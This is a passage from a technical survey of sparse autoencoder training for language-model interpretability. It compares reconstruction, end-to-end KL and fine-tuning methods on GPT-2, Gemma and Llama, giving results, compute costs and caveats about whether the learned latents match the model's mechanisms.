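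Interpretability is another separate property. Researchers usually measure it by how well a short description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. A latent may have an excellent description even though no later layer uses it. To address this, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale. The claim that the feature's value can be read from the activation is near the bottom. The higher claims, in ascending order, are that the learned direction is the network's own, that a component can substitute for the original, that the feature has a causal effect, and that it belongs to a correct account of the mechanism.

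Good reconstruction does not settle even the second of these claims. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. One common type of SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure came from the training method rather than the data. Researchers cannot run the same check on real models, because the correct directions are unknown. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, treats a good tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

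Accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee that the latents' effects combine simply. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, remove random subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt, keep everything else, including the error term, and record how the model's behaviour changes. They then predict the behaviour by adding up one fixed effect per latent. The share of the variation that this sum fails to explain measures how much the latents' effects depend on one another. Across six matched SAEs, this share did not track reconstruction quality, so choosing the SAE with the lowest squared error does not identify the one whose latents are easiest to reason about together.

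## Training experiments: matching the model's output from the start

Training with squared error may lead an SAE to use its few active latents for information that has no effect on later layers. One remedy is to include the model's output in the training loss. Braun and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in 2024, and later experiments compare other methods with theirs.

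Braun and colleagues suspected that a reconstruction-only SAE learns more about the structure of the text than about the network. One symptom is feature splitting, in which a general latent tends to break up into several narrower ones as the SAE gets more latents. This lowers the squared error even if the network treats all the cases alike. They wanted latents that are functionally important, meaning that they help explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution.

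### Three training losses

Let the SAE sit at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. As before, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ the one in the replacement model, so $\hat a^{(l)}$ is the SAE's own output. Let $z$ be the latent values, $d$ the size of the activation, and $y$ and $\hat y$ the next-token probabilities of the original and the replacement model. The baseline, which Braun and colleagues call local, is the familiar reconstruction loss:

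$$\mathcal L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The end-to-end loss drops the squared error and compares the outputs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The end-to-end loss with later-layer reconstruction also penalizes differences at every layer after the SAE:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2.$$

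Below, "output-only" means an SAE trained with $\mathcal L_{\text{e2e}}$ and "combined" one trained with $\mathcal L_{\text{e2e+ds}}$.

The combined loss has no squared error term at layer $l$. Braun and colleagues left it out so that the SAE could discard parts of the activation that the model does not use. They concede that the later-layer term partly works against this, because the residual stream carries any reconstruction error at layer $l$ into later layers.

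### How the gradient passes through frozen layers

An SAE can be trained on the language model's output while the model's weights stay frozen, because gradients can still pass through them. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which uses a KL term to adjust the decoder of an already trained SAE, describes the steps. The SAE's output replaces the original activation, the later layers compute logits from it, and the loss compares these with the logits from an unmodified run. The gradient then passes back through the later layers to the inserted activation, and from there into the SAE.

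The mathematics is short. With original probabilities $p$ and replacement probabilities $q$, the derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ with respect to the replacement model's logits is $q - p$. The chain rule turns this into a gradient at the inserted activation,

$$g = J^\top (q-p),$$

where $J$ is again the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty and the fixed length of the writing directions, the gradient for the writing direction $w_i$ of latent $i$ is $z_i\,g$, and the gradient for the latent's value is $w_i \cdot g$, which then adjusts the encoder. Squared error uses the same formulas with $g = 2(\hat a^{(l)} - a^{(l)})$. The two methods therefore differ only in the vector $g$ that arrives at the decoder's output.

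In the earlier example, the activation was $(10, 1)$ and only the second coordinate determined whether the model predicted "is" or "are". If the SAE outputs $(10, 0)$, the gradient of squared error is $(0, -2)$ and that of KL divergence is about $(0, -1.93)$, so both losses push the second coordinate up almost equally hard. If it outputs $(0, 1)$, the gradient of KL divergence is zero because the predictions are already right. The gradient of squared error is $(-20, 0)$, which strongly pushes the SAE to restore the first coordinate, even though no later layer uses it.

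In real text, $g$ also includes contributions from predictions at later tokens, so each training step needs whole passages with their tokens in the original order. Reconstruction-only training can use recorded activations drawn at random from many unrelated texts.

Alex Tamkin and colleagues had also trained sparse codes end to end in 2023, but they had to train the language model's weights along with the codes to get adequate performance. Braun and colleagues trained only the SAE, so they were still studying the original model.

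### The comparison on GPT-2 small

In the main experiment, Braun and colleagues inserted SAEs halfway through GPT-2 small, in the residual stream just before layer 6 (counting from zero). Each SAE had a ReLU encoder and 46,080 latents, 60 times the stream's 768 dimensions. They trained the SAEs on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each (about 410 million tokens in total) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For each loss, they trained a series of SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and compared them on 500 other passages. They repeated the comparison at layers 2 and 10, and ran a smaller version on TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

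The researchers tuned the architecture and training settings for the reconstruction-only SAEs, then used the same settings for the others, except for the learning rate, which they selected for each type. The design therefore does not favour the new losses.

To study individual SAEs, they picked three at each layer with a similar cross-entropy increase:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase (nats) |
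|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reconstruction-only | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Output-only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Combined | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Reconstruction-only | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Output-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Combined | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Reconstruction-only | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Output-only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Combined | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

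At layer 6, the output-only SAE uses 40% as many active latents as the reconstruction-only SAE and does the same damage. The combined SAE uses about half as many as the reconstruction-only SAE and does slightly less damage. The SAEs are only loosely matched on damage at the other layers. At layer 10, for example, the combined SAE does 18% more damage than the reconstruction-only SAE.

The paper's headline figure is that, at the same L0 (between 50 and 300), both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as reconstruction-only SAEs did. The gain varies with depth. At layer 2, with an L0 of about 18, the increase was 0.101 nats for the reconstruction-only SAE, 0.043 for the output-only SAE and 0.039 for the combined one. At layer 10, end-to-end training reduced the increase by only about a third. A reconstruction-only SAE with an L0 of 74.9 raised the loss by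 0.202 nats, compared with 0.131 for an output-only SAE with an L0 of 62.3 and 0.144 for a combined SAE with an L0 of 70.2. On TinyStories-1M, where most runs compared just the reconstruction-only and output-only losses, output-only training also did clearly better.

The number of live latents, defined here as those that fire at least once in 500,000 tokens, is weaker evidence. Fewer are better if the model's predictions don't get worse, since there is less to interpret. But Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate also reduces the count, while reducing performance only slightly, and that SAEs with larger gradients during training tend to have fewer live latents. At layer 6, the average gradient was about 27 times larger for the combined SAE than for the reconstruction-only one. Some of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 may therefore come from larger training steps rather than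 from the training objective.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as reconstruction-only training. At layer 6 on a single A100 GPU, the reconstruction-only SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes to train, and the two end-to-end SAEs took about 11 hours 20 minutes each. The extra computation doesn't explain the end-to-end SAEs' advantage, because reconstruction-only SAEs hardly improved with twice the data or with 100 latents per dimension instead of 60.

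End-to-end training can require much more extra compute for someone who trains many SAEs on a larger model. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) gives an example with six SAEs at a middle layer. End-to-end training requires two forward passes and a backward pass through the model, which take about four times the compute of one forward pass. These passes use the whole model, whereas recording activations for reconstruction-only training can stop at the middle layer, which halves the compute. Six reconstruction-only SAEs can also share one set of recorded activations. Multiplied together, these factors mean that end-to-end training can need up to 48 times as much language-model computation.

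### A different route to the same output

An SAE trained only to match the model's output is not penalized for changing the intermediate activations if the output stays the same. Suppose the original model computes at layer 8 that the next word should be "are", using information about the subject that is present at layer 6. The residual stream runs all the way to the output, so a latent at layer 6 could in principle write directly to the output direction for "are". The output would be the same, but anyone studying that latent would misunderstand what layer 6 contributes. The encoder has only one nonlinear step and takes one token's activation as input, which limits how much of the later computation it could replace. Even so, an SAE with tens of thousands of latents could learn many such shortcuts.

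The large errors that Braun and colleagues measured at the layers after an output-only SAE fit this account, but they arise partly because the SAE shortens the activations. Excluding the first token of each passage, activations at layer 6 averaged 92% of their original length with the reconstruction-only SAE and 31% with the output-only SAE. Before each attention or MLP block, GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard size (layer normalization), so shorter activations need not change the predictions much. Shorter activations are also associated with smaller latent values, which lower the sparsity penalty.

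The shrinkage does matter, however, because it increases the later blocks' influence on the result. If the stream at layer 6 has length 100 and the next block adds a vector of length 10, the addition is a tenth as long as the stream. If the stream shrinks to 31, the same addition is almost a third as long. When Braun and colleagues removed differences in length before comparing the activations, both kinds of end-to-end SAE looked much better, but the overall pattern was the same, so the output-only SAE also changes the direction of the activations.

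Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. Two output-only SAEs reached similar losses with quite different latents, whereas reconstruction-only SAEs learned similar latents each time. The researchers conclude that many sets of latents can produce the same output through different computations.

Another, less worrying explanation follows from the KL formula in the previous section. If a component of a writing direction has little effect on later layers, it hardly changes the loss, so the random start may determine its size. Two SAEs could then have latents with different writing directions but the same effect on the model. The seed experiment compares only the writing directions, so it cannot distinguish this case from a real difference in mechanism. Under either explanation, the writing direction of an output-only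 latent is poor evidence about which directions the original model uses.

Seed dependence doesn't seem to be limited to end-to-end training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and the usual sparsity penalty, the kind Braun and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK SAEs. The stability of the reconstruction-only SAEs in GPT-2 small may therefore be partly due to the encoder and the model's small size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the unstable ones have little individual effect. Some of the unstable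 latents divide up the same low-dimensional subspace in different ways. If the latents of output-only SAEs varied only in this way, their instability would matter much less, but the comparison of directions in GPT-2 small doesn't show whether they do.

### What the later-layer term repairs

The combined loss removes most of these problems in GPT-2 small. In the layers well after the SAE, the combined SAE's squared error was almost the same as the reconstruction-only SAE's. At layer 6 itself, the error was still higher, as expected, since the loss has no term there. The latents were similar across seeds. The running time and the trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy were about the same as with output-only training.

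The combined SAE learned only some of the same directions as the reconstruction-only SAE. Braun and colleagues matched each writing direction in the combined SAE with the nearest one in the reconstruction-only SAE, and the similarities formed two groups. Many latents had a close counterpart, but others pointed in very different directions.

Layer 10 provides an example of what such an SAE can omit. The direction along which activations vary most at this layer is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first token of a passage. The combined SAE reproduced the component along this direction nearly perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between input and output, but the correlation was only 0.262 at other tokens. The reconstruction-only SAE reproduced the component accurately at all tokens.

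To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component in the original model with its value from another text at all tokens after the first. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, the smallest among the 30 directions with the most variance. This direction is therefore a real counterpart to the unused coordinate in the example. The reconstruction-only SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while the combined SAE had two in the same region.

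The later-layer term contributed little to that success. Braun and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. A larger weight would have trained the SAE more strongly to copy the useless component. Researchers have to find the right balance between preserving the model's original computational path and dropping what the model ignores by trial, and Braun and colleagues say they did not search much.

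A small error at later layers also does not fully test whether the components reach the output by the same route as the original model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes sparse adapter layers that together approximate a target model. As a check, the researchers replaced only some of the target's layers with adapter layers. When they trained without the bridging loss, one term of the training loss, the error in the intermediate activations stayed low, but the KL divergence under partial swaps rose substantially. Activations can therefore be close on average and still differ in ways that the original layers are sensitive to.

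*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a related test for models in which transcoders replace all the MLPs at once and are trained on KL divergence. Each transcoder can read the original model's activations, read activations that earlier transcoders have altered, or be the only replacement in an otherwise unchanged model. If every transcoder computed exactly what its MLP computes, the three conditions would give similar results. But if the transcoder at layer 5 has learned to correct a mistake made at layer 4, it does something the original MLP does not, and its correction introduces an error when the activations are unaltered. The same reasoning applies to SAEs trained together at several layers.

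### Feature splitting, readability and a grammar test

If reconstruction-only SAEs waste latents on splitting, their writing directions should be close together. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of each direction to its nearest neighbour in the same SAE, where 1 means the two point the same way. At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.166 higher for the reconstruction-only SAE than for the output-only SAE, but only 0.04 higher than for the combined SAE.

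Among groups of similar latents, the combined SAE had some that fire on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while the reconstruction-only SAE had separate latents for "goes by", "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and other phrases. One region contained 67 reconstruction-only latents and three combined ones, all of which promote words that open a new thought, such as "However" and "Finally". The combined SAE had more latents in another region, however, with 48 compared to two from the reconstruction-only SAE. Most latents in that region fire on the marker between documents. The reconstruction-only SAE's latents for "killed by" and "goes by" may well describe the text accurately, but the output seems to require fewer such distinctions.

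To check whether the latents were still readable, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo describe each latent from the five texts that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the description to predict the latent's activations on 20 other strongly activating texts. They tested about 200 latents per SAE and compared the combined SAEs with the reconstruction-only ones. At similar L0, there was no significant difference at any of the three layers. At similar cross-entropy increase, the combined SAEs scored significantly higher at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10. The combined SAEs in those pairs were also about twice as sparse, so the most likely explanation is that later-layer training allows a sparser SAE without losing more of the model's behaviour, and that a sparser SAE is easier to describe. Output-only SAEs were not included in the published comparison, so whether their latents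 are equally readable is unknown from these results.

The NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper adds a test of subject-verb agreement. Braun and colleagues took a thousand sentence openings of each of four types and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained with the SAE inserted. They compared layer 6 SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases. On openings like "The athletes that the managers like", the model kept 79% of its preference with the reconstruction-only SAE, 105% with the output-only SAE and 96% with the combined SAE. A score above 100% means that the preference for the right verb became stronger. On openings like "The secretary near the cars", the combined SAE did worst, with 79% against 96% and 94.5% for the other two. No type of SAE was consistently better.

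They also kept only the most influential latents and set the rest to their average values. The output-only SAE needed fewer latents to score well than the other two, whose curves were similar. Output-only training therefore had an advantage here if one judges by the number of latents behind a specific behaviour, but adding the later-layer term removed it. The researchers call the grammar results inconclusive and suggest that a firmer conclusion would require averaging over many more tasks.

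### When the training target is also the grade

When Braun and colleagues began to train SAEs on KL divergence, the closely related increase in cross-entropy was already a standard measure of SAE quality. They raise the objection of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly.

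This argument is convincing as a defence of the training objective. An SAE that ruins the model's predictions has lost something the model needs. Squared error is also a proxy, with the faults described in the previous section, so training on it instead of the output loss is still subject to Goodhart's law.

The reply is a weaker defense of the grade. A reconstruction-only SAE is trained without reference to the model's output, so a low cross-entropy increase is some independent evidence that it has captured what later layers use. For an output-only SAE, the same low figure shows instead that the optimization worked and that the result generalizes to new text. The three SAEs at layer 6 have nearly equal scores, but those scores don't support equally strong conclusions about how the model works.

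SAEs that have learned little can also score well on output measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting values reached a KL divergence similar to that of fully trained SAEs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* reports three GPT-2 SAEs that had slightly lower KL divergence on web text than SAEs trained on squared error, but were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right name after "gave a book to".

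The SAEs should therefore be judged by tests that their training did not target. The output-only SAE did badly on two of these, the error at later layers and the stability of its latents. The combined SAE was trained to reduce the error at later layers, so that error is not an independent test of it. Its stable latents and good description scores do count in its favor, and the grammar test is neutral. These results make a reasonable case for the combined loss, but they do not prove that its latents are the model's own features.

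### Larger models and other encoders

The three kinds of SAE shared a model, a dataset and an architecture, so the experiment on GPT-2 small shows quite clearly that training for reconstruction alone did not make the best use of the active latents. Braun and colleagues did not test the significance of the differences over many seeds, which would have taken too much compute, but two seeds gave similar curves and the gap at layer 6 is large. A matched comparison on one small model cannot establish how big the gain would be elsewhere, and the gain was already smaller at layer 10 than at layer 6. Part of the gain might also arise because the sparsity penalty shrinks useful latents, and a loss on the output can compensate for the effects of this shrinkage on the predictions.

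TopK encoders have no such penalty. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) used them to compare output-only and reconstruction-only training, as baselines for a method that adjusts the language model to the SAE. All their SAEs had an L0 of 64 and were trained at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B. They used 2 billion tokens for Gemma and 4 billion for Llama, five to ten times as many as in the GPT-2 experiment.

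On Gemma, the reconstruction-only SAE brought the model's cross-entropy down to 2.60 nats after 59 hours but never reached 2.59. The output-only SAE reached 2.60 after 37 hours and 2.57 after 243. On Llama, the reconstruction-only SAE never reached 2.73, while the output-only SAE passed that level after 96 hours and reached 2.67 after 213. The advantage of output-only training therefore holds with a different encoder and on a much larger model. It is modest in absolute terms, about 0.02 to 0.03 nats on Gemma and more than 0.06 on Llama, and the last few hundredths of a nat took most of the training time.

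Karvonen trained SAEs, also for Gemma-2-2B, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active latents out of 65,000. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens in the same order. The end-to-end loss added KL divergence to squared error at the SAE's own layer, and the two terms were rescaled at every step to have equal weight. This keeps the SAE's output close to the original activation, whereas the combined loss of Braun and colleagues does not penalize error at that layer. With 160 active latents, reconstruction-only training did as well as the end-to-end version or slightly better. Karvonen suggests that squared error is an easier objective and good enough when many latents are available. A short end-to-end phase after ordinary training still helped with 160 active latents, as the next section describes.

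Karvonen also tested the SAEs on SAEBench. The fully end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy to the others but did notably worse on several tests, including RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. RAVEL checks whether editing the latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for a concept disables a classifier for that concept without disabling classifiers for other concepts. These results are the most direct evidence so far that end-to-end training can produce good predictions without more useful latents, and they occurred even though the loss included squared error.

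The cause is uncertain. Karvonen did not retune the learning rate for each loss in this comparison, and every batch was a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so its activations were closely correlated. Karvonen suspects that this correlation is the cause, but in short end-to-end runs, increasing the batch from two passages to 32 made little difference to the SAEBench scores. Karvonen also suggests that the tests may be at fault. SAEBench mostly rewards latents that separate human concepts neatly, so if the model's own representation is more tangled, an SAE that follows it closely would score lower.

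## Training experiments: a short fine-tune of the component or of the model

End-to-end training takes much more computation than training on squared error, and its latents can do worse on tests of individual concepts. It takes less computation to train an SAE on squared error and then fine-tune briefly using the model's output. Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE this way, while Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it. Both methods remove a large part of the cross-entropy increase within a few tens of millions of tokens, which suggests that much of the damage done by ordinary SAEs has a simple cause.

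### Fine-tuning the SAE

Karvonen's method has two phases. The first is ordinary training on squared error. In the second, which covers the last 25 million tokens, the SAE sits inside the frozen model and trains on

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\left(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

Both quantities are averages over the current batch, and the tiny constant only prevents division by zero. Because the training code recomputes $\alpha$ at every batch, the scaled KL term always equals the squared error. Braun and colleagues had set fixed weights by hand. A good fixed weight is hard to guess, since Karvonen found that the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalized.

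Suppose a batch contains only the token from the earlier example. Its activation is $(10, 1)$, and only the second coordinate affects the choice between "is" and "are". If the SAE outputs $(9, 0.9)$ at the end of the first phase, the squared error is $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$. The logit difference falls from 4 to 3.6, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.0016. Using the unrounded KL divergence, $\alpha$ is 626, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1.01 + 1.01) = 1.01$, the same as under squared error alone.

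The gradient, however, is very different. At the SAE's output, the gradient of the squared error is $(-2, -0.2)$, so the first phase pushes ten times as hard on the first coordinate, which no later layer uses, as on the second. The gradient of the KL divergence is $(0, -0.034)$, which $\alpha$ scales up to $(0, -21.6)$. Averaging this with the squared-error gradient gives $(-1, -10.9)$. The push on the second coordinate, which later layers do use, is now about eleven times as strong as the push on the first, which is still moderate.

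This works only if the training code treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the scaled KL term would simply be another copy of the squared error, with the same gradient, and the model's output would have no influence. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, spell this out. They fine-tuned a few of their SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with a slightly more general loss,

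$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the KL term and $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's version. They published no scores from before and after this step, so their release shows that the method is practical on larger models but not how much it helps there.

Keeping the loss at its old size matters for SAEs that also have a sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty in the example is 0.2, compared with a reconstruction loss of 1.01 in both phases. Averaging the squared error and the unscaled KL divergence would have cut the reconstruction loss to 0.506, doubling the penalty's relative weight, and latents would have started to switch off. The sparsity of ReLU SAEs still drifted somewhat in practice, so Karvonen added a rule that raises or lowers the penalty by 0.1% at each step to hold L0 at its target.

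When Karvonen dropped the squared error from the loss in the second phase, the cross-entropy on new text was virtually the same, but the squared error became much worse. Keeping it in the loss therefore has almost no effect on predictions, and it prevents the kind of drift away from the original activations that Braun and colleagues saw in their output-only SAEs.

### Results and cost

Karvonen compared a short fine-tune with full end-to-end training on the Gemma-2-2B SAEs described in the previous section. The fine-tuned runs trained on squared error first, then switched to the combined loss for the last 5% of the 500 million tokens. The fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the increase in cross-entropy that remained after training on squared error.

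On Gemma, the two-phase SAEs matched or beat the fully end-to-end ones with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. The loss of the 20-latent two-phase SAE was still falling when training stopped, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer second phase or a different learning rate. On Pythia-160M, Karvonen tested only one setting, 80 active latents out of about 16,000, and the two-phase SAE did slightly better.

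At the other extreme, with 160 active latents, squared error alone already rivalled full end-to-end training, and adding the short fine-tune improved the result further. The end-to-end runs used the same combined loss as the fine-tune for twenty times as many tokens, so they probably did not reach the best SAE that this loss allows. The likely reason is that the KL term is most useful once the SAE has a reasonable set of latents, though the untuned learning rate may also have held the end-to-end runs back.

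The compute savings can be estimated in units of one forward pass through the whole model over a million tokens. End-to-end training takes about four units per million tokens, or 2,000 units for 500 million. The two-phase method takes $475 + 25 \times 4 = 575$ units. If the SAE sits at a middle layer and the first phase runs the model only that far, the total drops to about 338 units.

Reusing activations increases the difference. Six SAEs trained end to end at that layer require 12,000 units, because each changes the later computation differently and needs its own passes through the model. Six two-phase SAEs can share one set of stored activations for the first 475 million tokens, so they require about 838 units in total, or 7% as much. The measured reduction in running time was about 50%, because training the SAE itself also takes time and Karvonen used neither of these shortcuts in the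 comparison.

Storing activations also lets one shuffle them across texts, which makes each batch more varied. In the two-phase method, only the last few percent of training is done without this shuffling. Karvonen used the same unshuffled data for every method, so the comparison leaves out any benefit of shuffling in the first phase.

### Fitting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues leave the SAE as it is and change how the language model responds to it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. Each weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training adds a correction:

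$$W = W_0 + AB.$$

Here $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows, so the correction has rank at most $r$ and far fewer trainable parameters than $W_0$. The corrections are trained with the SAE inserted, to minimize the KL divergence between the adapted model's predictions and those of the original model without an SAE, rather than the error in predicting the text itself.

With a JumpReLU SAE, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE. The number of active latents in this kind of SAE depends on the activation it receives, so a correction in an earlier layer could lower the loss by making more latents fire, which would make the code less sparse. They can adapt every layer with a TopK SAE because its number of active latents is fixed.

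The experiments used JumpReLU SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection and varied the SAE's width, sparsity and layer and the size of the language model. Training the adapters on 15 million tokens closed between 30 and 55% of the cross-entropy gap, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The improvement was larger for bigger models, up to Gemma-2-27B. The adapters had not converged, so longer training would probably have closed more of the gap.

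Adapting the model saved a lot of training time. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with an adapted model reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while the output-only SAE took 243 hours. Chen and colleagues adapted the model to a snapshot of the SAE after every tenth of its training, and the earliest snapshot was apparently enough. On Llama-3.2-1B, the SAE with an adapted model reached 2.73 nats in 9 hours instead of 96, but 2.70 took 70 hours instead of 156, and only the output-only SAE reached 2.67. These ratios may somewhat overstate the speedup, because nobody tuned the learning rate of the output-only SAEs, which were possibly still improving when training stopped.

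Adapting the model is especially useful when several SAEs are used at once, because their errors build up so quickly that circuit studies usually add the error terms back. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation lowered the cross-entropy from 7.83 nats (equivalent to a uniform guess among about 2,500 tokens) to 2.78 nats (about 16 tokens). With three SAEs, it lowered the cross-entropy from 3.55 to 2.45 nats.

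Chen and colleagues accept that the adapted model is no longer the original and that this rules out some uses. But they argue that inserting an SAE already alters the model, and that with the SAE in place, the adapted model's predictions are closer to the original's than the unadapted model's are.

Fine-tuning a model's layers around an SAE can make its outputs match the original model's more closely without preserving the mechanism that produced them. Suppose the SAE loses the information that a subject is plural. The adapted layers might learn to infer it from other latents, such as those for the word "several" earlier in the sentence. The model would again predict "are", but a circuit drawn through the latents for "several" would correctly describe only the adapted model. Adapting layers before the SAE creates a further problem because the latents then respond to activations that the original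 model never produced.

Chen and colleagues checked for such detours by comparing activations after the SAE with those of the original model. Adaptation brought the activations slightly closer to the original, whereas the output-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues had moved them much further away. This is evidence against large rerouting, but it doesn't rule out smaller detours. Adaptation also raised the loss on 37% of tokens. Some of this is expected from a method that imitates the original model, because the SAE's errors sometimes improve a prediction by luck.

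Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with adapting the model, using one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B and 25 million tokens for each method. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. It also leaves the model unchanged, so it is the better choice for most work on a single layer. No one has compared the two methods on many SAEs at once, where Chen and colleagues got their most impressive results.

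### Evidence for one shared error

Surprisingly, such different interventions help by similar amounts. Karvonen's explanation is that SAEs trained on squared error share one easily corrected source of error, and that each method removes most of it.

To test this, Karvonen added a small module after a trained SAE and left the SAE itself alone. One version was a low-rank linear map,

$$y = \hat x + UV\hat x,$$

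and another was a small MLP whose output is added to $\hat x$ in the same way. Each gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE. But when Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE first and then trained a module on top, the module added almost nothing. If the two had corrected different errors, their gains should have added up.

For the linear map, this is weaker evidence than it looks. Substituting the decoder's formula, with $b$ for its constant term, gives

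$$y = (I+UV)(W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b) = W'_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b',$$

which is just another decoder acting on the same latents. A fine-tuned SAE can already represent anything the map could do, so a well-trained one leaves it nothing to correct, however many kinds of error there were at the start. The MLP is nonlinear and cannot be merged into the decoder in this way, so its failure to add much is the more informative result.

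Stronger evidence comes from very small corrections. Karvonen applied low-rank updates to the SAE's own weights, and a rank-2 update captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. For an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a weight matrix has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 update to it has about 136,000 trainable parameters. A rank-2 change to the decoder can move the reconstruction along only two directions in activation space, by amounts that depend on which latents are active. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the gain from adapting all later layers.

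Karvonen did not identify the error. In ReLU SAEs, part of it may be shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, but the experiments with added modules used a TopK SAE, so shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

The success of the linear map suggests that squared error may give too little weight to a few directions that later layers are very sensitive to, as in the example with "is" and "are". If the first phase has already found the best decoder for squared error, no linear map placed after it can reduce that error further. A map that improves the predictions must then increase squared error in some directions to gain accuracy in others.

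In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero. At first, the pruned output had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. They then trained a single linear map on that output, with both FVU and KL divergence as objectives. The KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher. Adding extra terms to the map reduced the FVU further without improving the KL divergence. The experiment shows that a linear correction can repair most of the damage to the predictions while leaving a large error in the activation. It does not show that the correction has low rank, because the map was a full matrix.

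The correction also seems to depend more on what the latents add to the output than on when they activate. Fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder in Karvonen's TopK SAEs and in the wider of the two ReLU SAE sizes, but it changed the encoder more in the narrower size. *ScopeSAE* froze the encoder and trained only the decoder on squared error and KL divergence. This reduced the KL divergence from 495 to 98 without changing any latent's activation pattern, so labels based on the texts that activate each latent would apply equally well after fine-tuning.

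A comparison of two SAEs' latents would be fairer if both SAEs first received the same brief fine-tune. If one SAE increases cross-entropy by 0.15 nats and another by 0.10, the gap may come mostly from an error that the fine-tune would remove from both.

### Mixed results on SAEBench

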